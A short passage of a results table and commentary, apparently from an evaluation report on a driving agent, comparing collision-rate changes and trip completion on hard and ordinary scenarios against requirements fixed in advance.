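| Change in collision rate | −8 points (95% interval −11.2 to −4.8) | +0.02 points (one-sided upper limit +0.09) |
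| Requirement fixed in advance | A significant decrease | An increase of less than 0.1 points |
| Trips completed, before and after | 75% and 78% | 90.0% and 89.5% |

This agent meets both requirements. If it had collided 65 times on ordinary scenarios instead of 55, it would still have improved on hard ones, but the test on ordinary scenarios would not have ruled out an unacceptable increase in collisions.
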